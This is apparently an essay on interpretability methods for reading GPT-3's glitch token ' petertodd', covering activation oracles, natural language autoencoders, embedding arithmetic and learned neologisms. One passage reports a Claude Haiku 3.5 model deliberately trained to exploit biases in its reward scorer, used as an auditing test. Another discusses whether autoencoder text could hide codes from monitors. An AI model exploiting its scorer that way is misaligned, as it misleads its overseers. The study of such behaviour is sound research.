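Watkins did something similar with features in *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*. He replaced the embedding of a little-used token in Google's Gemma 2B with a vector built from a feature, then asked the model for a typical definition of this "ghost token". The definitions fitted a feature for mental images and insights well, but were only partly relevant to one for brief remarks. Good results often required adjusting settings such as the vector's length, which is easier when one already knows what the answer should be.

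In 2025, researchers trained models called activation oracles to answer questions about activations. An oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study (Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*). The researchers trained it on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction was or which tokens came before the activation.

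An oracle would let us ask directly whether the activation at " petertodd" has anything to do with villains, but the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found that simple changes of wording shifted the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about why users pick the memorable string "C4YOURSELF". They used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

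### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that doesn't need a question, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate code is English text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor then estimates $h$ from that text alone.

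Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a text earns a higher reward the smaller the error is. To judge an NLA, researchers compare $\mathcal{L}$ with $V$, the error that a reconstructor would make if it always output the average activation. The usual score is the share of $V$ that the NLA eliminates, known as FVE (short for "fraction of variance explained"):

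$$\text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}$$

It is 0 for a reconstructor that does no better than the average and 1 for one that makes no errors.

This objective doesn't require readable text. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer as if it were an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style helped keep the text readable.

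The NLA's texts can reveal things that a model doesn't write. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The texts referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

They also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the NLA's text to a mouse and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

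The result most relevant to rare tokens comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With an NLA, they could do so without the model's training data, but a sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model, so it already contained some of the model's unusual knowledge.

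The main known error is confabulation. The texts often include false claims about what the model has just read, and these didn't become rarer with training. They usually get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but this check is less useful for a single token such as " petertodd", because earlier positions can't contain any information about it.

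Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims in NLAs for Qwen3-8B by having a second language model reward true statements and penalise false ones. They did this only near the end of training, because doing it for longer made the descriptions vague. But the second model can only check claims against the source text, so it couldn't tell whether Qwen associates a strange token with evil.

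Since May 2026, anyone has been able to try NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Neither model shares GPT-2's vocabulary. A contributor has also trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-2 XL. The NLA works for simple concepts, but Neuronpedia's developers couldn't get it to reveal rhyme planning. GPT-2 XL is much weaker than the Qwen model, so an NLA built from it might not write useful descriptions at all.

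### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the text describes it truthfully. Denamganaï gives a mathematical version of this argument. If the verbalizer swapped "hero" and "villain" in every text, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the FVE would not change, but we would draw the opposite conclusion about " petertodd".

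Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes. Rewording the texts or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the information is unlikely to lie in odd phrasing. This wouldn't rule out a consistent swap, though, because a French translation would preserve it.

Denamganaï also tested the gap between identifying and describing, using the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model read an NLA's text and had to pick the true account of a conversation over several versions with one or two claims altered. Scores were scaled so that 0% was chance, measured with mismatched texts, and 100% was a perfect ranking. The language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it was given the conversation itself. But when the alternatives were accounts of different conversations, methods that used the NLA's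 text did much better, at least for Qwen.

In another experiment, a hint in the prompt sometimes changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple linear classifier could detect when this happened from the activation, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. So an NLA could correctly identify " petertodd" as a Bitcoin developer's name and still leave out whatever leads the model to associate the token with villains.

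### Activations unlike those in training

Unlike neuron descriptions, NLAs work from the residual stream, which contains the combined output of every neuron and attention head before the layer being read. If 2,000 neurons each push the model slightly towards evil, the NLA receives the total, so nobody has to add up the individual effects.

There is also some evidence that NLAs can handle vectors unlike those in their training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in "king" − "man" + "woman", which should give something close to "queen". At the most informative position, the NLAs for four models named the target word in 80–87% of texts and almost never named the subtracted word. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies where the NLA never named the target when given only the third word's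 activation ("woman" in this example). Lin and Chanin also gave an NLA the directions of sparse autoencoder features and sometimes got passable labels, though they don't know why this works.

These vectors were new to the NLAs, but they were built from familiar parts. "Queen" is a common word, so a sum near it is close to activations from ordinary text. The activation at an under-trained token may not be close to any of those activations. The verbalizer would still write its usual few passages, because its training doesn't reward it for saying that an activation is unfamiliar. Since it is a copy of the model, it may also add text that reflects the model's own tendencies instead of the activation.

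An NLA's verbalizer has to describe a vector that it receives in place of a token's embedding. GPT-3 had a similar task when Watkins asked it about " petertodd", because it received an unfamiliar vector where an ordinary embedding would be. It wrote fluently about tyrants and antagonists. If an NLA produced a similar text, we couldn't tell from the text alone whether the activation represented a villain or the verbalizer had made one up.

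A low cosine similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction would be a good reason to distrust the text, but a high one would be less conclusive, for the reasons Šekrst and Geld give. It would help to run the NLA on other glitch tokens and on random vectors of the same length. If villains appeared just as often in those descriptions, they would probably come from the verbalizer. If they appeared only for " petertodd", one could change "villain" to "hero" in the text, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model's next words changed too.

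## Is there a meaning in " petertodd" for ordinary language to capture?

A better way to read activations would help only if " petertodd" had a meaning. Watkins and readers of *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* have suggested four main explanations of GPT-3's responses to the token. The responses may have been noise, or they may have reflected the text that surrounded the token in training. The token's embedding may have been a direction that has no word for it, or it may have represented an archetype, a figure that recurs across many stories. These explanations overlap, since a token could acquire its direction from the text around it, but the sentence that best describes the token would be different under each.

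### An arbitrary vector

The simplest explanation is that training left the token's embedding more or less arbitrary, and that people found patterns in the resulting text. One reader called this the null hypothesis and compared the outputs to tarot cards. If this is right, the best description would be "a token that the model barely learned", and it would not need to mention villains or entropy.

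The consistency of the outputs doesn't rule out noise, because a random vector can produce consistent text. The embedding is randomized only once, at the start of training, and is fixed when training ends, so the model receives the same input every time. If that vector happened to lie slightly nearer to "tyrant" than to "teacher", the model would keep returning to tyrants. Another reader added that a language model builds on its own output, so once an odd vector has influenced the first word or two, the model continues from those words as it would from any others.

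Running a prompt 250 times can therefore show that an association is stable, but not that the model learned it from text. The controls show that " petertodd" differed from " gmaxwell", but two arbitrary vectors would differ too. The agreement between davinci and davinci-instruct-beta adds little evidence, because the second is a tuned version of the first.

The Bitcoin associations show that GPT-3 had learned something about " petertodd", but the token's association with villains could still be an accident. If so, a copy of GPT-3 trained with a different random seed would still associate the token with Bitcoin but not with villains, and other barely trained tokens would have equally stable themes of their own.

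### Usernames and hashes

Another reader started with where the string appears on the internet. Bitcoin developers' usernames often appear next to cryptographic hashes, long sequences of characters computed from a file or message. Todd (2014), for example, signed an email to another developer with a petertodd.org address followed by a 64-character hash.

People skip over a hash, but a language model in training has to predict every piece of it. Each character of a typical hash is one of 16 digits and letters. If all 16 are equally likely, the entropy of the whole hash is

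$$64 \times \log_2 16 = 256 \text{ bits}$$

and a model that hasn't memorised the hash can do no better than guess. The reader suggested that some of the token's strange effects arise because training rewards the model for reducing its uncertainty, while this token tends to come with text that is almost pure uncertainty. "SmartyHeaderCode", another glitch token, also often precedes hashes. The best description of " petertodd" would be something like "a Bitcoin developer's username, often followed by random characters".

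However, this explanation is about entropy as a property of text, while Watkins's evidence is about the word "entropy" and themes of decay. A model predicting a hash should write digits and letters, not bleak poems. One informal result that does fit came from a reader who gave davinci-instruct-beta the prompt *abase " petertodd"*. The model counted upwards in hexadecimal, the notation that hashes use, but "abase" contains "base", which may have suggested number systems. Todd's email is also weak evidence about the token, because the name there follows an @ sign, and the tokenizer splits the name into other tokens when there is no space before it.

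A looser version is more convincing. Cryptographers use "entropy" for the randomness of a key, so the word may have appeared near Todd's name in ordinary discussion. The hostility could have come from the attacks on Reddit that Greg Maxwell described, if some of them remained in the training text. A few unusual sources might also have combined to produce the associations of " Leilan". Watkins found that Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, in a region where people worshipped the goddess Inanna, or Ishtar, for centuries. He also found two pieces of fan fiction in which the game character Leilan fights Satan. Together these sources would account for the goddess, the Mesopotamian setting and the battle against evil, although nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-3 trained on them.

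The narrower claim about hashes would be easy to test on GPT-2 XL. If it is true, the model's next-token prediction should be more uncertain after " petertodd" than after other usernames, and hexadecimal digits should be more probable. Nobody appears to have published this measurement.

### Antagonist minus protagonist

A third reader began with the arithmetic of word embeddings, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". The difference "woman" − "man" doesn't correspond to any word. It is more like femininity without a context, and adding it to another word's vector moves that word in a feminine direction. The reader proposed that the embedding of " petertodd" is similar:

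$$e \approx (\text{antagonist} - \text{protagonist}) + 0.2\,(\text{technology} - \text{person}) + 0.2\,n$$

Here $n$ is a direction shared by words that begin with N, and the weights are only illustrative. Such a vector could explain why the token led to villains in so many fictional worlds, to AI, and to words like "neutrino". It could also explain why the model failed to repeat the token, because no word lies at that point in the space. There is no ordinary word for this vector, but we can still describe it in ordinary language as one that "makes the subject more hostile and slightly more technological".

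The reader tried to identify the direction by prompting davinci-instruct-beta. Asked to translate the token, the model gave "enemy" in Czech and "the Holocaust denier" in French, but "Feynman" in Chinese. The reader also gave it examples of words written as differences, such as "skilled" = "expert" − "novice". Its answers for " petertodd" included "dictator" − "president" and "antagonist" − "protagonist". The reader acknowledged that this proves nothing. The format calls for a pair of opposites, and a model that associated the token with villains for any reason could give the same answers.

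The geometry needs a correction too. The reader argued that difference vectors are close to the centre of the embedding space, as glitch tokens seemed to be. But in GPT-J the centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and subtracting one embedding from another removes the part they share. The result lies near the origin instead. Suppose that the parts specific to "antagonist" and "protagonist" each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. The squared length of their difference is $2 - 2(0.6) = 0.8$, and its distance from the centroid is about

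$$\sqrt{1.718^2 + 0.8} \approx 1.94$$

No GPT-J token is that far out, since even the outliers reach only about 1.3. One can repair the idea by starting at the centroid and adding a small multiple of the difference. This gives a point near the centroid, where " petertodd" is in GPT-J, though nobody outside OpenAI knows where it was in GPT-3.

### An archetype

Watkins doubted that linear algebra would explain why the token caused such erratic behaviour. Another possibility is that " petertodd" activated a general representation of the antagonist. GPT-3 may well have one, because it learned from an enormous number of stories, and most stories have someone or something that opposes the hero. Watkins suggests that even entropy fits, because if humanity is the hero of the whole training text, always building and organising, then entropy is its cosmic enemy.

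The best description of " petertodd" would be "the antagonist", a word that English already has. The best evidence for this is the breadth of the answers, which go beyond villains. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which Tarot card was closest to " petertodd", it chose The Tower, which stands for sudden, violent change, in 142 of 250 runs. The Devil came second with 35.

Some readers have gone further and treated the tokens as mythic figures inside the model, with " petertodd" as a destroyer or trickster and " Leilan" as a mother goddess who opposes it. One reader expected to find other tokens that stood for sun gods, prophets and great evil snakes.

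The weak point of the archetype explanation is that, even if GPT-3 had a general idea of the villain, it is unclear why a programmer's username would activate it. One reader answered that the concept is so important to a language model that some token will always end up attached to it, so with a different vocabulary, a different string would produce much the same outputs.

OpenAI's next vocabulary allowed a rough test because it had new glitch tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted". A reader who tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found them less interesting. The models usually treated " ForCanBeConverted" as an ordinary word that varied with the context, such as "impossible" or "innovate", and put it into a formulaic story. The reader suspected that training on human judgements had made the models blander, so the test isn't conclusive. GPT-2 and GPT-J also showed little sign of a universal antagonist.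 Watkins attributes this to their having too few layers.

### Feeding the model a chosen vector

Another reader pointed out that the idea of a direction without a word is testable. One would take a prompt that contains " petertodd", replace only that token's embedding with a vector of one's choice, and run the model as usual. Several choices would be informative:

| Vector in place of " petertodd" | What the result could show |
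|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | If many of them produce equally stable themes, the villains could be an accident |
| Centroid plus a multiple of "antagonist" − "protagonist" | If villains appear in every genre, this direction is enough to cause the behaviour |
| The same vector with the difference reversed | If heroes appear instead, the effect depends on the direction and not just on an unfamiliar input |
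| " petertodd" with its component along that direction removed | If the villains remain, they have another source |

Outside users could never insert a vector into GPT-3, because they could only send it text, and OpenAI's servers looked up the embeddings.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins sampled 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, inserted each point into GPT-J as if it were a token, and asked the model for a typical definition. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". At the distance of ordinary tokens, most definitions concerned membership of groups, power, states of being or the ability to do something. Definitions involving small round objects, holes and royal families appeared farther out.

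GPT-J's definitions of real words also decayed into these themes. Watkins moved the embedding of " hatred" step by step along one direction. At first, GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike, then as "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something", and eventually as a person outside a particular group. In *Mapping the semantic void III* (2024), Watkins measured this decay with repeated random displacements.

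GPT-3 defined several glitch tokens in the same style. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it gave "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture", and some of its other definitions matched GPT-J's word for word. So for many glitch tokens, GPT-3 may have given little more than a default answer. " petertodd" isn't among the eleven examples Watkins published.

Watkins then ran the experiment on sixteen open models, including GPT-2 XL, in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024). The title refers to a definition that was common among the models' answers, a person who is not a member of the Mormon church. In the most useful control, Watkins inserted no vector and asked for a definition of an empty pair of quotation marks. Two of the models gave the same non-Mormon definition, and GPT-2 XL gave a person who is not a member of the clergy or a religious order.

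These definitions therefore seem to come mostly from the prompt and from the lack of anything to define. Many begin "a person who is not a member of", and readers suggested that at a low temperature the model then keeps choosing the most obvious next word until it reaches one of the few well-known phrases that fit. They also suggested that if the model finds no information about the word, simple patterns such as repetition can determine the output, which would explain "a person who is not a person".

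Some definitions of random points were as eerie as anything about " petertodd". GPT-2 small defined one as "the moment when the light of the universe is extinguished". Watkins picked that line because it was memorable, and selecting lines that way can make noise look profound. The phrase "A word that is not a word" begins one of davinci-instruct-beta's poems about " petertodd", and two of the sixteen models also gave it as a definition of a random point.

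But villains are not among the sixteen recurring themes that Watkins lists, so models don't seem to fall back on them whenever a vector is unfamiliar. The comparison is imperfect because models tend to answer a request for a definition with dictionary prose and a question about characters with names. Decisive tests would put "antagonist" − "protagonist" or random vectors into Watkins's original prompts, but nobody appears to have published them.

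A reader suggested OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, which is especially good for this. It is about the size of GPT-3 and uses GPT-2's vocabulary, so it has its own embedding for " petertodd".

### New words for a model's concepts

Even if the test showed " petertodd" to be a direction with no name, ordinary language might still be adequate to describe it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept people have no word for, or that its behaviour might be too complex to describe briefly. A longer description could capture complex behaviour, but a concept without a word might require a new one.

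Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for coining new words for machine concepts, on the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They cite research that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so a machine's concept can be unfamiliar to experts and still learnable. New words would also remind readers that a machine's concept may differ from the human one, whereas someone who reads that a neuron represents "sentiment" will assume that the two match. Calling " petertodd" an antagonist could mislead readers in the same way.

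Hewitt and his co-authors' title is stronger than their argument, however. They accept that a long description might capture any concept, but object that it would be clumsy, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one and could never form a word like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that existing words can't capture the same concepts.

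Their method creates something like the opposite of a glitch token. They add a token to the vocabulary, freeze the rest of the model, and train only the new embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that contains the new word, $y_c$ is a response that shows the intended concept, and $y_r$ is one that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model assigns $y_c$ a higher probability relative to $y_r$.

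In tests on Google's Gemma, one new word made the model much more likely to write answers of a requested length, which the unmodified model never did. Another made its answers more varied. Without that word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. Random guesses would have a $1 - (8/9)^{10}$, or 69%, chance after ten attempts. With the new word, Gemma came much closer to that rate.

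Hewitt and his co-authors tried to learn a concept from the model only in the third experiment. They trained a word on responses that Gemma had rated highly, then asked for responses that were "extremely" or "extremely not" good in the new word's sense. Gemma rated these 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. The word evidently captured something, but people still had to read the responses to work out what Gemma rated highly.

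### Asking the model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 4B to describe words it had learned from examples alone, without definitions. It described one word, trained on deliberately wrong answers, as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

Such a description could be invented, so they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured how much of the behaviour survived. If $s$ is the resulting score, $s_0$ is the model's normal score and $s_1$ is the score of the training examples, the share recovered is

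$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the long descriptions in the table by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Gemma suggested the single-word synonyms.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
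| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a paragraph did nearly as well as the new word, while a single existing word did much worse. This is some evidence that ordinary language can capture such meanings, although most of these concepts already had simple English names. The results also show that one vector in place of a word can change a model's tone or truthfulness, which makes it more plausible that " petertodd" corresponds to a direction that no existing word describes.

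Gemma suggested a surprising synonym, "lack", for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

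"Entropy" might have been a machine-only synonym for " petertodd", a word that had some of the same effects on GPT-3 as the token without having its physics meaning for the model. In that case, looking for thermodynamics in the outputs would be a mistake. To test this, someone would have had to put "entropy" into the same prompts and compare the results.

A coined word helps only once both people and the model have learned it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation quality on average.

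### Too few words, no word, or nothing to describe

If a sentence describing " petertodd" predicts the model's behaviour badly, it may be too short. Longer descriptions should then do better, as paragraphs did better than synonyms for Gemma. For davinci-instruct-beta, a description could reasonably start with "antagonist", and a longer one would add cryptocurrency, technology and words beginning with N.

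If longer descriptions stop helping, there may be a concept with no word. A researcher could test this with Watkins's saved completions by training a new token in an open model on half of the " petertodd" stories and poems, then measuring how well it helps the model predict the other half. If the token helped much more than the best paragraph anyone could write, the outputs would have something in common that existing words don't capture. This wouldn't prove that GPT-3 represented it in the same way.

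The remaining possibility is that the token has no stable meaning to describe, because its effect in one kind of prompt doesn't carry over to another. In that case, neither a new word nor a longer description would help. " petertodd" shows some signs of this, since its associations changed with the wording of the question and from model to model. But davinci-instruct-beta did name villains from one fictional world after another. Ordinary English can describe that pattern, though an accurate sentence would have to specify the model and the type of prompt, such as "in davinci-instruct-beta, makes the villain a more likely answer to questions about fictional characters".
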